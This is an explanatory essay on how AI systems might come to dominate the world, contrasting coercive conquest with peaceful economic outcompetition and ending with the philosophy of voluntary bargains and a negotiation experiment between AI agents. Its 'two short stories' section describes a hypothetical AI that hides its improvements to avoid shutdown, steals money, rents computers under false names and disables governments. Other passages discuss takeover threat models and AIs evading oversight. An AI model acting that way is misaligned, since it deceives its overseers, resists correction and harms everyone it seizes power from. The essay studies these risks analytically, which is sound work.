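# Coercive conquest and peaceful economic outcompetition as forms of AI dominance

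## What it would mean for AI to dominate the world

AI dominance is a hypothetical condition in which AI systems hold most of the power that humans hold today. Writers describe two ways this could happen. In coercive conquest, AI systems gain power by force, threats, theft or fraud against the people and institutions that have it now. In peaceful outcompetition, they gain it through trade, productivity and investment within existing rules.

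In *Against Robotic Panic*, the economist Bryan Caplan recounts a debate with a fellow economist, Robin Hanson, over whether robots will eventually dominate the world and leave people unable to earn wages. Caplan cites three dictionary senses of "dominate": having control over something, being the most important part of it, and being far more powerful or successful than one's rivals. By Caplan's account, Hanson defended something close to "most important part" and, when challenged, accepted that tractors already dominate farming. The fear about AI concerns control, which in the tractor's case belongs to the owner, who steers it and keeps the harvest.

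The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Power-to can grow without making anyone worse off, as when a researcher gets rich by curing cancer and the patients get well. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination. Humans could also suffer incapacitation, where they can no longer build decent daily lives, or disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Much of the debate on AI takeover centres on disenfranchisement, and "disempowerment" usually means that humans can no longer steer their own future. People could live comfortably and still be disempowered in this sense, which is a large part of why peaceful economic outcompetition is hard to judge.

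### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for the ability to dominate the world, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined it in 2014 as a lead in technology and other means sufficient for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. The definition does not specify how the holder gained the lead or whether the holder ever uses it.

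Bostrom's own illustration is the United States, which was the only state with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and may have been able to dictate terms to everyone else. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The United States instead proposed, in the Baruch plan of 1946, to put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused. Bostrom doubts that an AI would hold back as readily. A state will rarely gamble all its territory on a small chance of gaining ten times as much, and conspirators who seize power have to fear a smaller conspiracy inside their own. A single AI agent with an open-ended goal might face neither restraint, and a big enough technological lead would let it act with little effort or loss.

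The capability needed to dominate the world also changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the winner has to withstand later challengers as well as present ones.

Forethought, a research organisation, contrasts military dominance with an economic route to the same advantage. A country that leads in AI might outgrow all the others economically without aggression or breaking international norms. Forethought discusses countries that use AI, but Bostrom's definition applies whoever the leader is. An actor that has peacefully and lawfully come to own nearly everything may be able to conquer the rest whenever it likes.

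### Two short stories

Suppose a company trains a system that becomes better than its engineers at designing AI. Over a few weeks the system improves itself and hides most of the improvement, because engineers who noticed might shut it down. It steals money through security flaws, rents computers under false names and persuades a few people to build equipment they do not understand. Once it calculates that nobody can stop it, it disables the communications and weapons of every major government in an afternoon. This is conquest, and it follows the stages of a scenario Bostrom described, in which an AI improves itself, prepares covertly and then strikes openly.

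Suppose instead that legislatures, over some decades, allow AI systems to sign contracts and hold property. Thousands of different systems work as engineers, accountants and drug designers. They need no food, housing or retirement, so they invest nearly all they earn. People sell them land, patents and shares at prices they are glad to accept. Wages for human work dwindle, but dividends and pensions rise because the economy is growing so fast. Fifty years later, without anyone having broken a law, humans own a hundredth of the world's wealth, and most of them live better than the rich do now.

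Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, expects something like the start of peaceful economic outcompetition. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that AIs whose goals differ from ours will campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property rather than try to overthrow institutions by force.

### Misaligned goals

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Bales explains why such a system might seek power. Some systems will choose actions that promote a goal, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Money, computers and technology help with nearly any goal, so systems with very different goals may all try to acquire them. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence. Nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a system's goals include respect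 for human flourishing.

The scope of an AI's goal also matters. Bales contrasts a trading system built to make as much money as possible, for ever, with one built to advise on a single trade within the next minute. Only the first has much use for controlling civilisation. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because of doubts about the argument and partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

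Even if the argument holds, it shows only that AIs would want power-to, not whether they would get it by force or through trade. The stock example of misalignment is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only more paperclips. In Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, this AI takes a job, invests its pay and buys paperclips, as long as it expects to get more paperclips that way than through a risky revolt. Misalignment is therefore compatible with both conquest and peaceful outcompetition. Which one happens depends on circumstances, and two of the most important are how fast AI improves and how many powerful systems there are.

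### How fast, and how many

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In a slow takeoff, courts and parliaments have time to adapt and AIs can join an existing economy gradually, whereas in a fast one humans have only the defences they prepared beforehand.

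The case for speed rests on a feedback loop. Bostrom writes it as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly while humans supply it. Once the system supplies most of it, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If the system supplies all the effort and recalcitrance is constant at *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence *I* grows exponentially. Growth is even faster if recalcitrance falls, but slows if recalcitrance rises steeply.

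Assadi uses a more recent version of this test, a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress keeps accelerating in a software explosion if *r* is above 1, and gradually slows if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has exceeded 1 in recent AI research. But that research had a growing supply of chips and data, while an explosion lasting weeks would have to rely on the chips already in place. Assadi therefore puts the chance of a software explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent.

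The speed of AI improvement affects how many projects end up dominant because it determines how much a head start is worth. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a system that drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later. The two projects overlap for half a year, but the leader finishes at month 12, while the rival's system only begins to drive its own improvement at month 15. Those three months might be enough for the leader to disable the rival permanently.

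AI dominance would create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can fend off any threat to its supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify. The alternative is a multipolar world, where several powers compete and none can overrule the others.

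Assadi thinks it matters a great deal whether there is one AI without peers or many AIs. A lone AI can rob humans without alarming anyone who matters to it, but if there are many, each has some reason to worry that it might be next. Barnett adds that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. In a comment under Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Barnett writes that inventing a gun gives little power to someone whose neighbours also have guns, and that being very clever gives little power in a world full of very clever agents. This is a good reply to the picture of one machine against a defenceless planet, but it is less reassuring over the long run, because rivals can merge, collude or lose. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

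### AI agents in late 2026

AI agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, can now do substantial professional work. The evaluation group METR measures them by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR put the horizon of the best models at about one hour on largely software tasks, and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. Even at that pace, it would reach a full working day by the end of 2026. This growth alone does not show that Assadi's estimate is too low, because developers were adding chips throughout. The agents own nothing themselves and are owned by people, firms and states. The legal scholar Peter Salib explains in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that the law treats AI systems as the property of their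 owners or makers.

### What ownership is, and how much of it humans would need

Ownership is a social arrangement that depends on other people's willingness to leave property alone, and on courts, police and ultimately armies that act if they do not. *On Owning Galaxies* describes property rights as entries in government databases, backed by violence and power, and concludes that they would not survive the arrival of something much more powerful than any government. The premise is sound, but the conclusion needs a further step, because weak owners today hold property securely among neighbours who could easily overpower them. Assadi explains this security by describing property as a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to do so. It is an open question whether AIs would keep expecting this. If they did not, humans would face expropriation, the taking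 of property without consent or fair payment, which a change of law could accomplish as thoroughly as an army.

Humans' relative share of the world's wealth or income can fall while their absolute level, meaning how much they can buy, rises. If the world economy grows a thousandfold and the human share of income falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, human income is still ten times what it was. Leong's post shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett objected that "disempowerment" in the paper covered two very different futures, one in which humans receive under 1 per cent of world income but live well and are treated decently, and another in which they are poor and oppressed. Barnett considers the first acceptable and more or less the default. Dung answered that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction, but that both outcomes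 would be significant.

If people received only 1 per cent of a vast total income, they could still buy plenty of anything that AI firms can make more of. They would have more trouble outbidding those firms for land or for influence over legislators, and they would have little to resist with if the owners of the other 99 per cent turned on them.

### The main parties

Several writers expect peaceful integration or want to bring it about. In *Prefer Law to Values* (October 2009, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*), Hanson compares humans among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to, who have few skills to sell and care mostly that the locals respect their property. Barnett and Assadi hold similar views. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that humans could live entirely on income from property, because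 AIs that robbed them might wreck capital markets in general. Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more pessimistic about the present. They model humans and AIs under today's law as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking the other even though both would gain from peace, and they propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. According to Assadi, they also assume that AIs will still want to hire people, which he does not.

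Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long debated Hanson, expects a sufficiently superior AI to take what it wants without needing to bargain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that humans can lose control without any seizure of power, as AI displaces them from the economy, culture and government.

Hanson's retiree could become Kulveit's displaced citizen a few decades later. If AI systems came to hold most of the world's wealth and power without coercing anyone, it is unclear whether humans would be secure in what they had left or would be disempowered later.

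## Telling conquest from peaceful outcompetition

The definitions of coercive conquest and peaceful outcompetition differ only in how AIs gain dominance. Neither definition specifies how much power humans keep or how well they live afterwards.

Writers on AI risk often use one word for both conquest and peaceful outcompetition. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?* defines takeover as a scenario in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. That definition covers power gained through an election as well as through a coup. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found that they differ in several respects and could cover different ranges of outcomes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the phrase means that AI systems operate outside anyone's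 control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, however this came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) even applies "disempowerment" to individual chatbot users who come away with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgements that are not really their own.

### Means, distribution and fate

It helps to ask separately how AIs got their power, who holds most of the power at the end, and how humans live. Each row of this table after the first changes one answer and keeps the other two.

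| Scenario | Means | Who holds most power | How humans live |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs earn and invest until they own most of the world, and human incomes rise | Peaceful | AIs | Well |
| AIs overthrow every government, then provide generously for people | Coercive | AIs | Well |
| AIs work and trade, but humans keep most of the shares and all of the votes | Peaceful | Humans | Well |
| AIs buy up what people need to live, and many people go hungry | Peaceful | AIs | Badly |

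Many people would object to the coup in the second row even if they were sure that comfort would follow, so they must care about means as well as results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either must explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

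### Barnett's peaceful and violent disempowerment

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes peaceful from violent human disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps eventually to a very low level, but humans and AIs live together cooperatively, without major violence or catastrophe. Barnett would not count the outcome as peaceful if AIs later turned hostile and tried to annihilate humanity, or if they subverted law and politics so completely that humans lost all their rights. He would also not count it as peaceful if they stole all of humanity's wealth and left people dramatically poorer, or if they heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive.

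The ban on theft restricts the means AIs can use, but the ban on heating the atmosphere is harder to read that way. AIs could overheat the planet by running power stations and data centres that they lawfully own, without attacking or robbing anyone. Barnett could fairly answer that killing people with heat is violence, much as poisoning a river is. But he also describes the peaceful outcome as "mutually beneficial", which is a condition on results. In this version, then, peaceful disempowerment turns out well for humans partly by definition, because the worst lawful outcomes do not count as peaceful.

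Barnett later drew the distinction more clearly. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had argued in *The future of AI is already written* that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely are inevitable. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objected that they ignored humanity's capacity to choose, and quoted a 2023 comment in which Barnett had called a gradual handover to AI "very bad". Barnett replied that he should have distinguished violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from peaceful or voluntary disempowerment, in which humans willingly transfer it through legal and economic processes. He thinks the peaceful kind will probably be good or at least neutral. That is a prediction, which events could prove wrong, and the moral defence of his judgement is a separate matter.

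The later version still requires the transfer to be lawful, non-violent and willing, but a transfer can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a parliament can lawfully confiscate farms from unwilling owners, and an AI that trades without a licence breaks the law even though its customers may be willing.

### What humans would lose

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment (domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement) by what humans lose, regardless of the means AIs use. Bales largely avoids judging how bad each loss is, though "domination" implies a judgement because it means illegitimate power.

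The analysis also implies that humans need not lose power when AIs gain it. The argument that they must assumes that one party's gain is always another's loss. This is true of domination, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But instrumental convergence is a reason to expect AIs to seek power-to, which can grow without loss to anyone. The argument therefore also has to show how AIs' gains would hurt people. For example, AIs might buy scarce resources or use their wealth to control others.

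Power over people is not always domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. An AI that hires people is a harder case. On one view, power over someone is domination unless its holder exercises it for that person's benefit. On another, it is not domination as long as the person does in fact benefit. Bales favours the first view, but it seems to imply that every employer, human or AI, who hires people only to make a profit dominates them. On the second view, an AI that pays its workers well does not dominate them.

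How much control AIs would want over humans depends on their abilities. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AIs are strong enough to control humans but still gain something from human work or have something to fear from human resistance. AIs far above that zone would have little reason to give humans orders. They could still want the land and minerals, though, so people could lose their livelihoods even to AIs that had no interest in giving them orders.

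Peaceful means could lead to any of the three losses. Critics accuse the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to gain power over weaker countries, and Bales suggests that AIs could do the same. AIs could also incapacitate people by buying up scarce necessities. And humans could keep most of Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way, leaving humans with no say in most of what happens. Bales hesitates to call this last case disempowerment, because people could still build a flourishing civilisation of their own.

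### Buying up the farmland

In Kulveit's thread, a commenter asked Barnett about AIs that break no laws but buy agricultural land for other uses, until many people can no longer provide for themselves. Another commenter worried that AIs would end up owning everything, including all rights to water, partly because nobody had felt strongly enough about guaranteeing people a minimum.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen in a booming economy. AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable even as total output grows. Suppose a household spends a fifth of its income on food. Its income then triples, but data centres and solar farms push up the price of land until food costs twenty times as much. The same diet would cost a third more than the household earns, though films and medical advice might be almost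 free.

Barnett answered that it would be bad if a large fraction of humans became destitute and died, and equally bad if humans were the cause. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects automation to create so much abundance that welfare payments, charity, family support, dividends, asset sales and some jobs reserved for humans will keep most people adequately supplied. His argument is about how likely the farmland case is, so it doesn't affect whether the case would count as conquest or peaceful outcompetition.

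The farmland case is peaceful outcompetition if judged by its means, since every owner sold willingly. The people who go hungry may never have owned any land, and nobody asked for their consent, but the same is true when a human developer buys a farm. The commenter suggested that one might call the purchases an indirect form of violence, but then whether the sale of a field was violent would depend on the price of bread some years later. The farmland case is terrible because of what happens to people, and it seems better to say that peaceful outcompetition can starve them.

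### Paying to change the law

Suppose that companies owned by AIs fund candidates, research institutes and advertising within the spending rules, and an elected parliament then rewrites property law in the companies' favour. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a loop, in which economic power influences regulation and the new regulation brings more economic power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company for AI agents, the "A-corp", treats the danger as a political problem with political remedies, because humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Those remedies depend on voters and representatives being able to resist the companies' money.

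Some new laws are easy to classify. A parliament that cuts taxes on data centres is practising ordinary politics, but one that hands people's houses to AI firms without payment is expropriating them, and police will enforce the law against owners who refuse to leave. Barnett would not call the extreme version peaceful either, since he excludes a complete subversion of law and politics.

Many cases fall between conquest and peaceful outcompetition. Imagine an annual tax of 5 per cent on property that its owner does not put to "productive use". If the property earns nothing, the tax takes half of it in about fourteen years. A human government might adopt such a tax for respectable reasons, and few people would call it conquest. If AI firms paid for the campaign to introduce it, the fact that they followed existing rules would not settle whether this was conquest, because they paid to change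 those rules. It would also matter whether they lied, which would be fraud, and whether voters could realistically repeal the tax once they saw its effects. A campaign that also changed who may vote would look much more like a seizure of power.

### Force that nobody mentions

AIs might obey every law even though everyone knows they would win a war. Bales, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, counts the ability to control people illegitimately as a form of domination, whether or not anyone uses it. If AIs ran the armed forces and much of the economy, humans would probably be dominated in this sense even if no AI ever gave them an order. Bales allows an exception if AIs build institutions that restrain one another.

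Unused force can also affect prices. Suppose a mine is worth 100 to its human owners, but they think they have a one in five chance of losing it for nothing if they refuse to sell it to an AI. Keeping the mine is then worth only 80 to them, so they accept an offer of 85. The AI has made no threat and may not know that the owners are afraid. The owners may also have no one to appeal to. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) disputes the view that power and misalignment are enough to doom humanity, but it describes humans and AI as living in "statelessness" if no third party can enforce the rules between them.

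The sale should be compared with one to a weak buyer. If the owners would have sold to a powerless firm at the same price, the AI's strength made no difference, but if they would have held out for 100, fear lowered the price by at least 15. Philosophers disagree about whether a sale of the second kind is coerced. It would also be hard to tell which kind had occurred, since there may be no weak buyers in a world of powerful AIs.

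The claim that "they would win a war" also assumes that the AIs would act together. In a comment under Leong's post, Barnett points out that it is easy to pick out groups of humans who together control more than 99 per cent of the world's wealth. Such a group could take over if it united, but its members do not act as a group. Dung replied that a single powerful agent with no concern for anyone else would be different. The owners of the mine have much less to fear if the AIs around them are as divided as rich people are. Deterrence can also protect humans. Bales imagines that they might keep Earth because they have weapons that would survive an AI attack and make attacking too harmful to the AIs.

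### Hiring the army and the police

AIs could acquire an army by hiring one. They might offer soldiers and police officers twice their pay to join private security firms, and then sell the firms' services back to governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats military power grabs and the concentration of wealth through rapid growth as separate dangers. Its military examples involve automated forces, which someone might capture through political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions from insiders or cyberattacks. AIs that hired people would need none of these methods and would turn wealth directly into force.

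Participants in Kulveit's thread disagreed over how much force matters. One argued that the powerful have always needed the labour of ordinary people and mostly treated them badly anyway. In this participant's view, their treatment improved when firearms made mass armies worth having, and it will worsen once AI weapons make those armies useless. Kulveit doubts that force is so special, because one kind of power can be converted into another. For example, a state that does not depend on taxes can hire mercenaries against its own population. He adds that modern armies are already small and could put down far more unrest than they do, and that economic power and culture help to restrain them. If AIs supplied both the wages and the culture, neither would do much to restrain armies.

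How to classify this case depends on whose orders the recruits obey. Guards who protect an AI's warehouse and answer to the courts are ordinary employees. If they would obey the AI against the courts, it has a means of conquest, because it can use them to coerce everyone else even though they took the job willingly. Conquest begins when the AI uses them that way or threatens to. Until then, the case is another example of force that nobody mentions.

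### When no AI wants power

In the last case, ministers, managers and pension funds hand their decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better and competitors are doing the same. None of the systems is trying to gain anything. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes this passive loss of control from the active kind, in which AIs circumvent or oppose human oversight, and covers only the active kind. Bales likewise reserves "takeover" for AIs that actively seize power. Kulveit and colleagues think the passive kind alone could permanently disempower humanity.

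Barnett's 2023 comment, which Kulveit quoted, combines conquest and peaceful outcompetition. In his scenario, humans retire and give AIs "all the keys of power", keeping only their titles. The AIs serve them willingly at first, but their values drift until they decide to stop listening. The handover is peaceful, and it gives the AIs the power they would need for whatever they do afterward. Barnett says this scenario is still his best guess at how things could go wrong.

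Shares of wealth are a poor guide to who is in control, because humans could own every company in the world on paper and decide nothing. The important questions are who makes the decisions and whether people can take them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and achieve them, and argues that people can lose some of it to AI far less capable than a superintelligence. Humans could also lose control without any AI gaining it, in which case they would be disempowered but not dominated by AI.

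### A working definition

The most useful definition classifies AI dominance by how AIs gained it. Dominance is coercive conquest if AIs could not have gained it without force, threats, theft or fraud. A firm that grew rich by trade but once cheated a supplier is therefore not a conqueror. Expropriation counts as coercive even when a parliament orders it. Dominance is peaceful outcompetition if AIs gained it through trade, productivity and investment within existing rules. This holds even if some of the AIs wanted power or people fare badly afterwards. If AIs win most of the world's wealth by trade and later use it to seize the rest, that is peaceful outcompetition followed by conquest.

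Two kinds of case remain undecided between conquest and peaceful outcompetition. In one, AIs lawfully pay for changes in the law that gradually erode human property or political rights, with no single act of expropriation. In the other, people accept worse terms because they fear force that no AI has threatened to use.

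## Whether a bargain can be voluntary when one side is far smarter and stronger

Peaceful outcompetition would consist largely of bargains, which count as peaceful because both sides agree to them. Philosophers disagree about what makes an agreement voluntary, and most of their disagreements apply to bargains between very unequal parties.

Suppose an AI firm offers each of the 4,000 residents of a farming town $80,000 a year for life, twice what most of them earn now, in return for all the town's land and water. Every resident signs, although no human can fully evaluate the contract, because it is thousands of pages long and ties the payments to energy prices, crop yields and the firm's dealings with other AIs.

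### Threats and offers

Modern discussion of coercion begins with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his test, P coerces Q if P, wanting to stop Q from doing something, credibly warns of a bad consequence that P will bring about if Q does it, and Q holds back partly for that reason. Offers have much the same structure, since a salesman also promises one result if the customer pays and another if not. But refusing a threat leaves Q worse off than the baseline, which is the course of events Q could otherwise expect, while refusing an offer does not. A robber's victim could have expected to keep both wallet and life, but a customer who declines to buy a holiday could never have expected a free one.

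By this test, the firm has made the town an offer, because residents who refuse can keep farming. The firm would be making a threat if it said it would pollute the river unless they accepted.

The word "expect" is ambiguous, because it can refer to what usually happens or to what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the moral one.

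If AI firms had been diverting the town's river every summer for years, the choice of baseline would matter. A proposal to stop in exchange for the land would be better than what residents expected, but it would still be a threat if the river was rightfully theirs. After decades of AI dominance, people might expect very little, and a baseline based only on their expectations would make almost any proposal look generous.

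Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book uses a moral baseline. To coerce, the proposer must threaten to make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right, and must leave no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates the appeal of such moralised accounts with two employers. One tells a worker to do the job or lose it, and the other demands sex on the same terms. Only the second seems to coerce. Kiener also reports the objection that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce too, but legitimately. A moralised account also requires people to settle their rights before they can identify coercion, and the parties may disagree about whether the town has a right to its river.

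Nozick's test also requires the coercer to communicate something, so an AI that says nothing coerces nobody, however frightened the sellers are. Joan McGregor, whose account the Stanford entry also describes, looks at bargaining power instead. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if it takes advantage of the weaker party's dependence on it and of its own power to influence whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil. An AI would therefore be coercing the owners of a mine if it lowered its bid because they were afraid of it, but not if it bid what it would have bid anyway. McGregor's account seems to handle unspoken force better than Nozick's because it depends on what the AI does with its strength, though outsiders might struggle to find that out.

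### When every other option is bad

Now suppose that AI-run farms elsewhere, owned by other companies, have made food so cheap that the town's farms cannot cover their costs. Nobody has threatened the residents, but those who refuse the firm's offer will be destitute within a few years.

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that such a choice can still be voluntary. Natural limits on people's options do not make their choices involuntary, and limits that other people impose do so only if those people had no right to act as they did. He imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The two favourites marry, then the next two, and so on. The last pair would each have preferred any of twenty-five others, but they marry voluntarily, because everyone ahead of them was entitled to choose someone else.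 Nozick thinks a worker who must take a job or starve is in the same position. On his view, the town's choice is also voluntary, provided the rival farms violated nobody's rights.

The marriage example is persuasive partly because people can live unmarried. If the last two people would die unless they married, calling their marriage voluntary would sound odd, even though everyone else's rights would be the same. Nozick also says that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, a limit that matters for the town's water.

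The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that rights cannot settle whether someone is forced to do something. If they did, a justly convicted murderer would not be forced to stay in prison, since the guards have every right to lock the door. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with one key that will let out only the first person to use it. Each is free to leave as long as the others don't try, but they cannot all leave. Cohen thought workers were in a similar position, because any one of them might start a business but most could not. Likewise, the firm could truthfully tell each resident that there was a job in the city for someone with their skills, even if the city had only thirty.

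In *The free market, force and choice* (2004), Serena Olsaretti distinguishes being free from choosing voluntarily, and criticises Nozick for defining both in terms of rights. She argues that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard of well-being. A woman in a desert city may be free to leave, but if she stays because the desert would kill her, she does not stay voluntarily. Another woman may be unable to leave because of an electric fence, yet stay voluntarily because she has everything she wants there.

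By Olsaretti's test, residents who sell to escape destitution do not sell voluntarily, regardless of who ruined their farms, but residents who would have taken the $80,000 a year anyway do. This difference affects who should bear the losses if the deal goes badly, because Olsaretti argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that people can be held responsible for such losses only if they chose voluntarily. She also accepts a critic's point in that paper that beliefs matter. If the firm's advertising had wrongly convinced residents that farming was finished, they might sell because they believed they had no alternative, even though they did.

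Her test does not show that anyone should cancel the sale. A patient who agrees to surgery to avoid death has no acceptable alternative either, but the surgeon should still operate. Cancelling the town's sale would return the residents to farms that cannot support them.

### Buyers who remove the alternatives

*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) tries to explain, without appealing to rights, how an offer can be coercive. The recipient must strongly prefer another feasible starting position to their current one, and the person making the offer must be actively keeping them from it. Zimmerman gives the example of two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach and offers him a terrible job. The other finds him there and offers the same job. Both may exploit him by paying unfairly little, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

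Lawful purchases can also count as prevention. Zimmerman is inclined to say that someone who quietly corners the market in penicillin and then charges a sick person an outrageous price coerces the buyer, while someone who happens to own the last penicillin after an accident destroys the rest only exploits the buyer. If the AI firm had bought the reservoir that feeds the town's wells and made its offer when they ran dry, the offer would probably be coercive on Zimmerman's account, even though every purchase was legal. If a drought had dried up the wells instead, the same offer would be exploitative at worst.

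The firm's motive may matter too. Zimmerman thinks a prosecutor coerces a defendant if he brings a serious charge he cannot prove to frighten the defendant into a plea bargain, but not if he believes the charge. By the same reasoning, an AI might be coercing the town if it buys the reservoir to weaken the town's bargaining position, but not if it buys it to cool its computers.

Lawrence Alexander objected that preventing something cannot be reliably distinguished from merely not helping. According to Anderson's encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers*, Alexander pointed out that capitalists could give workers all their capital. Workers would prefer that, so refusing would count as "preventing" it, and nearly every wage offer would be coercive. Zimmerman can reply that declining to give is not active prevention. But owners also use fences and police to keep other people off their property,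 and an AI firm that owned most of a region would exclude people on a large scale.

### What courts do about defective bargains

These accounts are mostly about alternatives and pressure. If the town had thriving farms and plenty of water, there would be little wrong with the sale by their standards, even if the residents still did not understand what they had signed. A bargain can be defective because one side has no acceptable alternative, because it cannot understand the terms, or because the other side has manipulated what it wants. The firm could manipulate the residents if its chatbots spent two years as their tutors and companions and slowly made them long for city life.

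Contract law in common-law countries has separate doctrines that roughly match these defects. Under the doctrine of duress, a party can escape a contract if an improper threat left them no reasonable alternative. This resembles Wertheimer's account, which he developed partly by surveying American legal reasoning. Hard competition is not an improper threat, so the doctrine would not help a town whose farms had failed.

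Undue influence covers unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the other party or has their trust, such as a carer or a solicitor. English courts sometimes presume it when a trusting person agrees to something that calls for an explanation, and the stronger party must then rebut the presumption. Companion chatbots fit this doctrine well if a court accepts that people can place that kind of trust in software.

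Unconscionability concerns the terms of a contract as well as how the parties reached them. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a US appeals court said it involves one party lacking meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour the other. The store's contract let it repossess everything a customer had bought on credit if she missed payments on the latest item. A judge can see what is wrong with that clause, but if no human can evaluate the terms of the town's contract, no human judge can say whether they are unreasonable. Courts could refuse to enforce any contract that the weaker party did not understand, but that would also void most insurance policies, because the policyholders don't understand them.

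Courts can sometimes change the terms of a bargain instead of cancelling it. In a 1903 English case, the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope" from a ship in danger. The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200, which was still enough to make the rescue worthwhile. A similar remedy would suit a destitute town, since its residents need a better price more than they need their land back.

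### Experiments with unequal negotiators

Participants in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) were in a position similar to the town's because they had a stake in bargains that AIs made. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to sell and might want to buy. Claude agents then haggled without human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

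On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants barely noticed such gaps, rating the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The participants were volunteers trading trinkets with colleagues, so they may have had little reason to scrutinise the prices.

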